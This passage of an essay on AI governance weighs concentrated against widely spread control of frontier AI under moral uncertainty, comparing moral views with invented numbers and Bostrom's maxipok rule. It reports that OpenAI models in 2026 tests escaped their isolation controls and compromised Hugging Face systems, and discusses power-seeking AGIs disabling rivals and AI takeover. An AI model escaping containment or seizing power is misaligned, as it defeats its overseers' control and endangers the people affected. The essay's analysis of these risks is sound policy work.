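# Choosing between concentrated and widely spread control of AI under moral uncertainty

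## What is being decided, and what moral uncertainty is

One question in artificial intelligence (AI) governance is how many people or organizations should control the most capable AI systems. Governments could try to keep these systems in very few hands, perhaps in a single project, or they could let many companies, states and private users hold systems about as good as the best. The choice matters most to people who expect AI to give its owners great economic and military power. If it does, concentrating control leaves fewer people able to start a catastrophe, but those few may end up ruling everyone else permanently. Spreading control makes that outcome less likely, but makes violent disorder or even human extinction more likely.

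People disagree about this choice partly because they disagree about facts, such as how easily a small group could use AI to make a biological weapon. They also disagree about moral questions, such as how bad permanent rule by a few, even fairly decent rule, would be compared with the death of everyone. Philosophers have not settled that question, and governments cannot wait until they do. The study of moral uncertainty, a small branch of ethics, is about how a person should act while such questions are unsettled.

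### From one controller to open access

Concentration means that few actors, or in the extreme case one, control the most capable AI and the power it gives. Diffusion means that many independent actors control AI near the level of the best existing systems. These are directions on a scale that runs from a single controller (a state, a company or a faction inside either), through a handful of competing companies and then a crowd of developers, to open access, where anyone can download a model and run it. Using a model doesn't count as controlling it, because a customer who rents one over the internet keeps access only as long as the developer allows.

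In November 2026, in a case near the concentrated end, the American developer OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, only a small group of vetted customers received it at first. OpenAI said that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. The company had taken a similar approach in September with its general model GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full power. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that such limits are meant to create a "defender's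 window", a short period in which defenders can repair software before the means of attacking it become widely available. This approach concentrates one dangerous capability in a market where several companies compete at the frontier, which is far from giving a single controller power over AI.

The French company Mistral spread control of its model Large 4 by publishing the weights, the trillion or so numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, and Mistral cannot recall the copies. According to a Russian-language news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral warned that the safeguards on its own servers are not included with the weights, so people who host the model must build their own.

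Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and on 3 December found the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These lags measure general ability, and a specialised skill such as hacking may spread faster or slower. As a rough guide, a developer who restricts a capability today delays its arrival in open models by a few months.

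### Five outcomes

Most of what people hope or fear from either course falls under one of five outcomes.

- A good open future: no catastrophe happens, many people keep a real say in how things go, and civilization can still notice and correct its mistakes.
- Disorder: large-scale conflict or misuse by many armed actors that stops short of extinction. It may kill very many people, but the survivors can rebuild.
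- A tolerable permanent regime: a few people or a fixed set of institutions rule for good, and their subjects live reasonably well but can never change the arrangement.
- A cruel permanent regime: rule is equally permanent, and the rulers inflict great suffering or do not care to prevent it.
- Extinction: no human beings remain, whether or not something else, such as an AI, carries on.

The two permanent regimes are forms of lock-in, a state of values, institutions or power that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Extinction and the cruel regime are existential catastrophes, which include extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The tolerable regime is a borderline case because its subjects have permanently lost something, and whether that loss is drastic is partly a moral question.

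### How the number of controllers shifts the risks

The argument that concentrated control prevents catastrophe starts with weapons. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay about which long-term dangers deserve priority, describes a hypothetical future in which advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilization at all later times by 5%. The figures are assumed for illustration, but the choice between concentrated and widely spread control of AI involves the same trade-off. A sole controller has fewer rivals to race against and fewer armed opponents to fight, and it can police dangerous technology everywhere. The same conditions remove the pressures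 that have toppled or softened governments in the past. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-term effects of AI, adds that people who become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator need never hear an opposing argument. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, compares ordinary people in such a world to peasants whose interests medieval kings had no need to consider.

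When many actors hold strong AI, each can resist the others, no one group can impose its values, and people in a society that has gone wrong can learn from its neighbours or flee to them. But each new holder also adds another chance of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each actor has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest. With n actors, the yearly chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for five actors and about 63% for a thousand. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for concentration, because it ignores that more holders also means more defenders, and that a sole controller with no one to restrain it may be more reckless than one of a thousand. Rivalry can also do harm without any accident or terrorist attack. Bentham's Bulldog thinks powers competing for space might squander its resources on conflict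 or rapid expansion.

Spread control may also fail to last. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between artificial general intelligences (AGIs, which in their usage are strategic, power-seeking systems of general ability). The first one to develop can attack its rivals and disable them permanently, unless the next has put up a defence in time. One system therefore ends up alone whenever

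attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system trails the first. If the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability drops to about 0.3%. How long an attack or a defence would really take is anyone's guess, so the model mainly identifies what to watch: a policy that lengthens the leader's lead makes a lone winner more likely, even if nobody intends one.

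Either path could also end badly through misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, its own models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. Under concentration, one misaligned system might hold all the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think many systems are safer for this reason. If each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a world with one AGI has a 10% chance of going well, while a world with a large population of them has about a tenth on humanity's side, and humans might survive as partners in a coalition. They concede that long wars between the systems could kill humans as bystanders. Their argument also assumes that each system's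 chance of sharing human values is independent of the others'. Developers copy one another's training methods, so a flaw in one system may well be a flaw in all, and having many systems would then protect humans much less than if the chances were independent. Bentham's Bulldog points out that a partly aligned AI might disempower humanity but leave it alive, which would be lock-in.

### How a regime could become permanent

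Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, heirs thought differently, soldiers disobeyed, neighbours invaded or new inventions upset the balance of power. Lock-in may be possible because advanced AI could remove these causes one by one. Forethought, which takes the core of its argument from an earlier paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a dominant power might do it. The power would write a constitution and train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It would build police and military machines that obey the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It would store copies of the AGI's weights in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Because systems that keep learning may drift from their original goals, it would reload the original from time to time to check the later versions.

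The rulers themselves might last as well, as digital copies or through medicine that stops ageing. They could also design their subjects, since most future minds would probably be artificial, and a ruler who chose what those minds wanted would have no rebels to suppress. Rulers would not need total control at the outset. A government secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those to gain forty more, so a long future could depend on a fairly short period of dominance.

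Settling space could also lead to lock-in, even without a world ruler. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker. Hitting a target light-years away is hard, and defenders can surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, whoever arrives first would keep their territory, and their values would last there. Spreading control widely would then also lead to lock-in, with different values fixed in different territories, some perhaps good and some cruel. An early lead inside the solar system could have a similar effect. The essay *how to make the future better* notes that space resources could supply a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough for one country or company to outgrow all others without fighting.

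These arguments concern machines that nobody has built. The enforcement scheme assumes that a ruler can give an AGI a fixed goal and be sure that it keeps it, and the Hugging Face episode shows how far developers are from that. A regime that tried the scheme too early might lose control to its own enforcers, which is a different kind of lock-in. The claim about star systems is also conjecture, and Forethought itself observes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. Still, the scheme breaks no known law of nature, and copying, storing and comparing software are ordinary practice.

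### The objection that it all washes out

Some people who care about the long-term future think little of this matters. They argue that dictatorships, world wars and changes of values have come and gone, and that the effects of any such event fade over enough time. Extinction is the exception because it is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this position persistence skepticism and rejects it. If the skeptics are right, the choice between concentration and diffusion becomes much easier, at least for someone who looks only to the very long run, because the main harm of concentration would be temporary while the extinction it might prevent would be permanent.

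*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, makes an unusual version of the objection. It argues that even a power that dominated Earth would meet competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so permanent rule is not at issue. That seems correct but not very comforting, because a billion years of cruel rule would be as bad as almost anything a moral theory could describe. If star systems are easy to defend, the regime might also survive the aliens' arrival.

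The argument from history is more serious. Forethought replies that constant change in the past had causes, chiefly mortality, technical upheaval and outside competition, and that AI could remove them. Change can be unpredictable for a time and still settle into one lasting outcome. Forethought also questions whether extinction is so special. It estimates a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and about even odds that aliens would settle this region of space if no civilization from Earth did. If such successors would do as well as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. An AI that displaced humanity would also probably carry on a civilization of its own. A sceptic who calls that outcome worse in the long run must already believe that it matters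 who shapes the future, and it is then hard to see why it should not matter which humans do.

The reply works only if the mechanisms of lock-in work, so it does little to settle the dispute, which still depends on the evidence about those mechanisms. *Beyond Existential Risk* says lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever enforce a constitution reliably has good reason to assign it a lower probability. This is a disagreement about facts, though the facts are hard to establish.

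### Agreeing on the facts and choosing differently

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates the other kind of disagreement with a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do. The tax would make people alive now poorer and people in the future better off, but the ministers do not know whether to pass it because they do not know how to weigh one group against the other.

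AI gives rise to the same situation. Suppose that Ines and Tomas sit on a committee that must vote on a treaty to put all frontier AI under a single agency. They have read the same studies and agree on every probability. Without the treaty, the chance of extinction this century is 4% and the chance of a tolerable permanent regime is 5%. With it, the chances are 2% and 20%. Disorder and cruel regimes are equally likely either way, and a good open future takes up the rest. Let E be how much worse extinction is than a good open future, and R how much worse the tolerable regime is. If both of them weigh losses by their probability, the treaty is the better choice when

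0.02 × E > 0.15 × R,

that is, when extinction is more than seven and a half times as bad as the regime. Ines thinks that it is fifty times as bad, because it wipes out every future generation, and she votes for the treaty. Tomas thinks that it is three times as bad, because people who can never again govern themselves have already lost much of what makes survival worth having, and he votes against. More research on bioweapons or on dictators would not bring them together, unless it moved the probabilities a long way.

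A third member, Mara, finds both views plausible, so her uncertainty is moral. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, here a moral theory. Mara has a credence of 60% in Ines's view and 40% in Tomas's. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, all things considered. Some theories only rank options by choiceworthiness. Others also indicate how large the gaps are, so that one option may be slightly better than a second and far better than a third. MacAskill and colleagues ask which option is appropriate, meaning the one a rational and morally conscientious person with those credences would prefer. That option may differ from the one the true moral theory recommends, since Mara does not know which theory is true.

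### Following one's favourite theory

The simplest rule is for Mara to act on the theory she thinks most likely to be true. She would vote for the treaty and give Tomas's view no weight. The rule is easy to apply, and it never requires her to compare the size of a wrong on one theory with the size of a wrong on another, which may be impossible.

The first defect of the favourite-theory rule is that it ignores stakes. The forum essay *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* gives the example of Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has 75% credence in a theory on which fish experiences don't matter, and 25% in one on which they matter a tenth as much as human experiences. The fish curry scores 10 on the first theory and −90 on the second, while the tofu curry scores 5 on both. Under the favourite-theory rule, Devon follows the theory he finds most likely and buys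 the fish. Compared with buying the tofu, he gains 5 points if that theory is right and loses 95 if the other one is. He would still buy the fish if his credences were 51% and 49% and the other theory had a thousand times as much at stake.

A defender of the rule can answer that Devon's case is unusually simple because both of his theories measure human pleasure in the same units, so 5 and 95 are comparable. Ines and Tomas share no such unit, and if nobody can say which of them has more at stake, the rule can't be faulted for ignoring the stakes. This answer has some force against exact sums but much less against rough judgments of the stakes, and most people would think it odd to risk what may be a monstrous wrong for a trivial gain.

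The other defect, which does not depend on any comparison between theories, is that the rule's result can change with how theories are counted. Mara's 60% might cover two versions of Ines's view that differ only over whether animal suffering counts, with 35% on one and 25% on the other. If they are counted separately, both trail Tomas's 40%, and following the rule means voting against the treaty. Yet Mara has not changed her mind about anything, and both versions of the view she thinks more likely still favour signing. A defender might propose to count theories as one when they agree in every possible choice, but these two disagree about factory farms, so they would still be counted separately. Counting them as one whenever they agree on the choice at hand would restore Mara's 60%, but it would also turn the rule into a different one, "choose the option most likely to be right", under which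 Devon would still buy the fish.

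## How moral views rank extinction, disorder and permanent rule

Ines thinks extinction is fifty times as bad as a tolerable permanent regime, so in her view the regime keeps 98% of the value of a good open future. Tomas thinks extinction is three times as bad, so in his view the regime keeps about two thirds. People usually derive ratios like these from broader moral views, which also differ, sometimes by enormous factors, on how bad disorder and cruel regimes are.

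### Adding up everyone's wellbeing

Total utilitarians rank outcomes by their total wellbeing and count future people as much as the living, so their ranking depends heavily on how long civilization lasts. Huemer (2020), in an essay on the case for tyranny, supposes that humanity survives for a million years at about today's population of 8 billion, with lives of 80 years. That makes 100 trillion lives, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. He admits these inputs are guesses.

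On these numbers, extinction is a vast loss, while disorder is a small one if the survivors rebuild. A war that killed half of humanity would take 4 billion lives, or 0.004% of the future population Huemer imagines. The loss would be far greater if the war left worse institutions behind or made a later extinction more likely, and nobody has a good estimate of how much greater.

*Beyond Existential Risk* notes that society under a perpetual dictator might be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. A total utilitarian would rank permanent rule far above extinction if the subjects' lives were worth living, and far below it if their lives were worse than no life at all, because so many people would live under the regime. If she supports a sole controller because she expects decent rule, she should oppose one on learning that the rule will be cruel,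 even though her moral views haven't changed.

Even decent permanent rule might waste most of the future's potential value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers a case where humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future, if humanity survives, is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising the surviving future to the best feasible level would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If something like this is right, a comfortable regime that freezes civilization at a tenth of its potential is a disaster in total utilitarian terms. But the regime's harm is only the loss of the improvement an open society would have made, which might be small. MacAskill thinks the weakest part of his case is the claim that anyone can do much to improve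 the far future.

Da Silva, of the University of Toronto, gives another argument against placing so much weight on extinction. He argues that on most plausible theories that judge acts by their consequences, extinction is bad mainly because of the wellbeing it prevents, and large enough gains to the present generation could make up for that. This is logically correct, but on Huemer's figures each of the 8 billion people alive would have to gain the equivalent of 12,500 lifetimes. The argument matters more to someone who expects humanity to die out fairly soon anyway.

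### Counting only the people who exist

Many people doubt that a life which never begins is a loss to anyone. If only existing people count, extinction is terrible because it kills everybody now alive, and the missing generations add nothing to the loss. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a calculation of this kind on Econlib (2008). Valuing a life at $10 million, he puts the cost of exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million lifetime risk at $70 billion. That equals 7,000 expected deaths, whereas Huemer gets 100 million from a risk of the same size. A reader replied to Caplan that the end of civilization would also prevent a future that might last billions of years. The two camps disagree about whether that future should count.

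Disorder matters far more if future people do not count. A war that kills half of humanity is then roughly half as bad as extinction. Permanent rule by a tolerable regime is a mild harm, because the living lose their say for the rest of their lives and the permanence adds almost nothing. Someone with this view who fears war in the next twenty years might welcome a single controller of AI and worry little about lock-in. Timing also matters a great deal, since an extinction in 2200 would kill hardly anyone now alive.

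Taken strictly, the view implies that it is not wrong to condemn people not yet born to endless misery. Few people accept that, so many of the view's supporters add an asymmetry: creating a happy person does no good, but creating a miserable one does harm. This moves a cruel permanent regime to the bottom of the ranking, far below extinction, because nearly all its victims would be people who do not exist yet.

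Handfield's *A good exit* gives people whose moral views start from those now alive a reason to care about human survival. He argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. A woman reviving a dying language, for example, wants it to have speakers after her. Handfield also expects impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening the end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. But partial attachments don't clearly favour survival no matter who rules. People are attached to particular ways of life, including self-government, and a citizen who has spent her life defending a republic loses something if it is abolished for good, even if her grandchildren live comfortably.

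### Self-government for its own sake

MacAskill leaves aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process, a question some people consider central. They think that a ruler whom nobody can remove wrongs his subjects even if he feeds and protects them well, much as a guardian would wrong a competent adult by running her life for her. One argument, familiar from the philosopher John Rawls, is that political liberty supports self-respect, because people who can never take part in governing learn from their exclusion that others regard them as lesser. The ability to leave matters too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against world government partly because people harmed by it could not "vote with their feet", and warns that it could degenerate into totalitarianism.

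Someone with this view puts a good open future first and disorder second, because the survivors of a war can govern themselves again. The permanent regimes come much lower, but it is difficult to defend a firm claim that even the tolerable one is worse than extinction. Most people who ever lived had no say in who ruled them, and hardly anyone thinks it would have been better if they had never been born. A defender of the claim can answer that political change was still possible after the time of medieval peasants, whereas a permanent regime rules it out. This difference may justify ranking the regime far below an open future, but it doesn't obviously justify preferring that nobody exist. The case against concentrated control usually doesn't depend on that extreme claim, as the example below shows.

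Another objection is that self-government has often produced great cruelty. Bentham's Bulldog argues that nearly every society has committed atrocities it failed to recognise, and points to the tens of billions of animals in factory farms today, many of them in democracies. A supporter of self-rule can reply that an open society can at least recognise its mistakes and stop making them. This is a good but instrumental reason to value openness, and a total utilitarian can accept it too.

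### Giving suffering priority

People with suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and some hold that only suffering matters. They often appeal to extreme cases, noting that almost nobody would accept an hour of torture in exchange for an hour of bliss. The strictest version ranks extinction first, because no one is left to suffer, followed by a good open future. Disorder and a tolerable regime come somewhat lower, and a cruel permanent regime is worse than all the others by orders of magnitude. Opponents object that the painless death of everyone would then be no loss, which most people find very hard to believe. Supporters can add a strong duty not to kill, or adopt a milder version. MacAskill's draft estimate, which accounts for moral uncertainty, gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness, enough to make cruel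 regimes much worse without making extinction attractive. Bentham's Bulldog worries about digital equivalents of factory farms. The open future's high rank is therefore also uncertain, because a free society could build such farms too if its citizens didn't care about the minds inside.

### Whether a dystopia could be worse than extinction

In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, 65 million of them in Maoist China. He argues that rulers needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power and used most of it to force people to change how they lived. If so, a permanent ruler who wanted only power might run something close to the tolerable regime. Caplan observes that leaders tend to shift from remaking people to keeping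 control, but also that repression introduced as a temporary measure tends to stay.

The best thing Caplan can say for totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last. In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), he asks whether that was inherent or a lucky accident. Their weak point was succession, as killing fell sharply after Stalin died and Mao's successors let people return to fairly normal lives. A totalitarian state also had to let its future leaders see the outside world or fall behind its rivals, and what they saw demoralised them. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government. He gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, and suggests that when countries unite against threats to humanity, "unification itself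 is the greater threat."

This argument is more about how likely tyranny is than how bad it would be. Caplan thinks most other catastrophes are very improbable, and nuclear war is the only other danger in the book that gives him pause, so the risk of tyranny looks large by comparison. Someone who thinks AI or engineered diseases have a several per cent chance of killing everyone can agree with all of his history and still prefer unification. His 5% estimate, which he describes as guesswork, also covers regimes that last only a thousand years. That is 0.1% of Huemer's million-year future, a small loss for a total utilitarian unless the cruelty is extreme. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a truly lasting regime below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

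Caplan also gives a reason to doubt that a sole controller would keep humanity safe. Subjects of a totalitarian state are afraid to report bad news, and leaders' quirks decide the fate of millions. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A single controller might likewise miss the warning signs of a pandemic or a misbehaving AI. Caplan cautions against taking this argument too far, because such regimes have been effective at goals they could reach by brute force, and policing dangerous laboratories may be one.

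In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord classes an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but stays locked in a terrible form, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. The reasoning is that extinction is so bad largely because it destroys everything humanity might have become, and an unrecoverable dystopia destroys that too. The people living in it also suffer, which is why 80,000 Hours considers it as bad as extinction or even worse. A 2017 Global Priorities Project report, quoted in Annabaa (2020), makes a similar claim about a particularly brutal world state.

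The argument for treating permanent tyranny as equal to extinction depends on the tyranny being unrecoverable. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing in any century would last 10,000 years on average, far longer than any human institution has lasted, but only 1% of a million-year future. People might still escape such a regime, whereas extinction is irreversible. So anyone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because the future is lost should want very strong evidence that a tyranny would be permanent before treating the two as equals. Someone more concerned with the misery under the regime would already find 10,000 years of it monstrous, even if it eventually ended.

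A dystopia can arise without a dictator. Pablo (2023), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good, distinguishes dystopias that a few people enforce from undesired ones, which nobody wants. For example, when people share a resource they all depend on, each may do best by consuming it without restraint, regardless of what the others do, and together they ruin it. The same could happen among rival holders of powerful AI. Spreading control therefore guards against a tyrant much better than against an undesired dystopia.

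Longtermists think the most urgent priorities concern the very long future. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024), Pettigrew points out that most ways of making a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, even if by a smaller amount. Someone who maximises expected value can accept that, but someone averse to risk gives extra weight to the worse outcomes and may then have to prefer extinction.

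A rule associated with the philosopher Lara Buchak shows how. Start from the value of the worst outcome, then add each step up to a better one, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that far. (An ordinary expected value uses the probability itself.) Suppose that a surviving humanity has a 70% chance of a happy future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a miserable one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. The risk-averse value is

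−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2,

which is just below extinction. At a 75% chance of happiness it would be 12.5, and survival would be better again. With the square, the switch comes at about 71%, and a stronger aversion to risk would move it higher.

Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule, but he leaves open whether to accept the conclusion or to treat it as a sign that a premise is wrong. One reply is that it is unclear whose attitude to risk should count, since most of the people affected do not exist yet, and the choice itself affects who will exist and what attitudes they will have. A more practical reply is that extinction is not the only remedy open to a risk-averse person. Someone worried about a miserable future can try to make it less likely, for example by keeping power out of the hands of a single ruler, while leaving a happy future possible. This seems the better answer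 wherever such options exist, and the choice between concentrated and spread control offers many. Even so, a cautious person can't treat every reduction in extinction risk as a clear gain.

### An example with invented numbers

A small example can show how these views differ on the same choice. All of its numbers are invented, and the probabilities are not forecasts. A government can choose Concentrate (a single controller), Diffuse (open access to frontier systems) or Share (a few projects under outside checks). The example evaluates the results under three moral views. The survival view is similar to total utilitarianism but more moderate, the self-rule view values self-government for its own sake, and the suffering view gives priority to preventing suffering. The example leaves out the view that counts only existing people, because its verdict would depend mostly on when each outcome occurred.

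| Outcome | Concentrate | Diffuse | Share | Survival view | Self-rule view | Suffering view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good open future | 50% | 55% | 54% | 100 | 100 | −1 |
| Disorder | 5% | 20% | 12% | 50 | 50 | −5 |
| Tolerable permanent regime | 35% | 9% | 22% | 80 | −20 | −5 |
| Cruel permanent regime | 5% | 1% | 2% | −50 | −100 | −1000 |
| Extinction | 5% | 15% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns under the three options give probabilities, and those under the three views give values. Extinction is zero on every view, but the units differ, so 100 on the survival view can't be compared with 100 on the self-rule view. Moving from Diffuse to Concentrate makes extinction 10 percentage points less likely and disorder 15 points less likely, but it makes permanent regimes 30 points more likely and the good open future 5 points less likely.

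To get an expected value, multiply each outcome's probability by its value and add up the results. For Concentrate on the survival view, this gives

0.50 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.05 × (−50) + 0.05 × 0 = 78.0.

| View | Concentrate | Diffuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival view | 78.0 | 71.7 | 76.6 |
| Self-rule view | 40.5 | 62.2 | 53.6 |
| Suffering view | −52.5 | −12.0 | −22.2 |

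Concentrate is best on the survival view, and Diffuse is best on the other two. Share is second on all three.

The survival view puts Concentrate only 1.4 points ahead of Share. This ranking is most sensitive to the value of the tolerable regime, which accounts for 28 of Concentrate's 78 points. If that value falls from 80 to below about 69, Share comes first, and if it falls below about 42, Diffuse does. Share would also be slightly ahead if the problem Caplan worries about, rulers who hear no bad news, raised Concentrate's risk of extinction from 5% to 6.5% and lowered the chance of the good future by the same amount.

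A stricter total utilitarian might not choose Concentrate. She would probably value disorder more highly, because most of the future remains once the survivors rebuild, and rate a cruel regime as bad as a good future is good. With disorder at 90 and the cruel regime at −100, Share scores 80.4, Diffuse 79.2 and Concentrate 77.5. Risk aversion doesn't change the order under the survival view's original values. With the squared-probability rule, Concentrate scores 62.3, Share 59.9 and Diffuse 52.6, because a cautious chooser also dislikes Diffuse's 15% chance of extinction.

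Whether a permanent regime is tolerable or cruel matters more than any of this. If every permanent regime in the example were tolerable, the survival view would favour Concentrate, with 84.5 points to Diffuse's 73.0. If every one were cruel, it would favour Diffuse, by 60.0 to 32.5. If the same fraction were cruel under every option, Concentrate would be best up to about a quarter, Share between about a quarter and a third, and Diffuse above that. Someone who cares mainly about survival therefore needs to know a good deal about who the controller would be.

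The self-rule verdict is less sensitive to changes in the assumed numbers. Diffuse stays ahead until the value of the tolerable regime rises from −20 to about 46, so a person can reject the claim that such a regime is worse than extinction and still oppose Concentrate. Share would catch up with Diffuse only if the probability of extinction under Diffuse rose from 15% to nearly 24%, with the increase again taken from the probability of the good future.

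On the suffering view, the ranking depends almost entirely on how likely a cruel regime is under each option. The value of −1000 given to a cruel regime affects how far apart the options are but not their order, since Diffuse would still come first if the regime were only slightly bad. The order does depend on the 1% chance of a cruel regime under Diffuse. If that chance rose to a little over 2%, with the extra taken from the tolerable regime, Share would be better than Diffuse, and at a little over 5% even Concentrate would be. Undesired dystopias, or a patchwork of territories with cruel rulers in some of them, could easily raise the chance by that much.

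## Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Comparing the three options by expected value requires assigning a value to every outcome on every moral view, and few people would trust those values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule called maxipok that requires much less information. Someone who follows it chooses the option that maximises the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

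### Bostrom's rule and his argument for it

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced maxipok at the end of a survey of the ways humanity could die out or ruin its future. He offered it as a rule of thumb and granted that people clearly have moral aims besides preventing the worst disasters. He hoped it would help them set priorities, since people tend to put effort into projects that feel good, and preventing a disaster that has never happened brings little of that feeling.

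He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction entirely, so every option has the same worst case, and maximin gives people no reason to work on preventing extinction rather than enjoy the time they have left. Maxipok avoids this result because it takes into account how likely the disaster is.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gave the main argument for putting existential risk first. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that if each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling space loses the potential for more than 10 trillion lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes less than 1% of the available time. Cutting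 the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding that delay, and any delay a policy could realistically cause would last years or decades. For standard utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four".

Greaves makes the same point in terms of expected value in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. With so much at stake, anything that makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely could be worth a great deal. This is persuasive on views that add up good lives and don't discount later ones, but less so if only people alive now count. Bostrom reckoned that sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people, which is terrible but comparable to the toll of poverty and disease. Some people with that view might hope to live long enough to enjoy an advanced civilization,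 so they would want progress to be quick as well as safe and would have to trade speed against safety.

The argument compares existential risk only with delay. Beckstead (2013) objected in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that it therefore does not favour reducing existential risk over other ways of changing humanity's long-term potential. A permanent loss of quality can matter much more than a delay, which is trivial next to the lifetime of a galaxy. If civilization is nearly certain to survive, a policy that makes the whole future 5% worse does about as much harm as one that adds five percentage points of extinction risk. Giving a single controller the most capable AI could make the future permanently worse in this way.

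### Whether a tolerable regime is acceptable

Four of the five outcomes in the invented example are easy to classify. The good open future is acceptable, and so is disorder, because the survivors can rebuild. Bostrom classed even a decade-long Nazi-style empire as a disaster from which humanity could recover. Extinction and the cruel permanent regime are catastrophes. The choice between the options therefore depends on whether the tolerable permanent regime counts as acceptable. The table gives the chance of an acceptable outcome under each option.

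| If the tolerable regime counts as | Concentrate | Share | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 90% | 88% | 84% |
| A catastrophe | 55% | 66% | 75% |

Under maxipok, a government should choose Concentrate if it counts the tolerable regime as an acceptable outcome, and Diffuse if it does not. Share ranks second in both cases.

The definition of existential catastrophe doesn't settle whether the tolerable regime is acceptable, because the regime is permanent but the loss may not be drastic. Bostrom imagined a small group using the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to rule the world. He wrote that whether this would be an existential disaster depends on the group's values. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* interprets a "drastic" loss as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. By that standard, Ines and Tomas, the two committee members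 who disagree about the treaty, should both call the regime acceptable, since even Tomas thinks it keeps about two thirds of the value of a good open future. Both should then vote for the treaty because it halves the risk of extinction, even though Tomas thinks it does more harm than good overall. A lower bar for "drastic" would give the opposite answer. A comfortable regime that keeps civilization at a tenth of its potential has surely curtailed that potential drastically, yet a total utilitarian would much prefer it to extinction. Longtermists disagree even about whether losing 10% of the future's value would be drastic.

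*Beyond Existential Risk* notes that persistence skeptics should instead maximise the probability that a civilization of human origin survives. In the example, the probability that humanity survives is 95% under Concentrate, 90% under Share and 85% under Diffuse. But an AI takeover would still leave a civilization of human origin, so the ranking could change depending on how much of each option's extinction risk comes from AI takeover rather than from, say, engineered diseases.

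An official who is unsure how to classify the tolerable regime can still use maxipok. Let q be her credence that the regime is acceptable. The chance of an acceptable outcome, in per cent, is then

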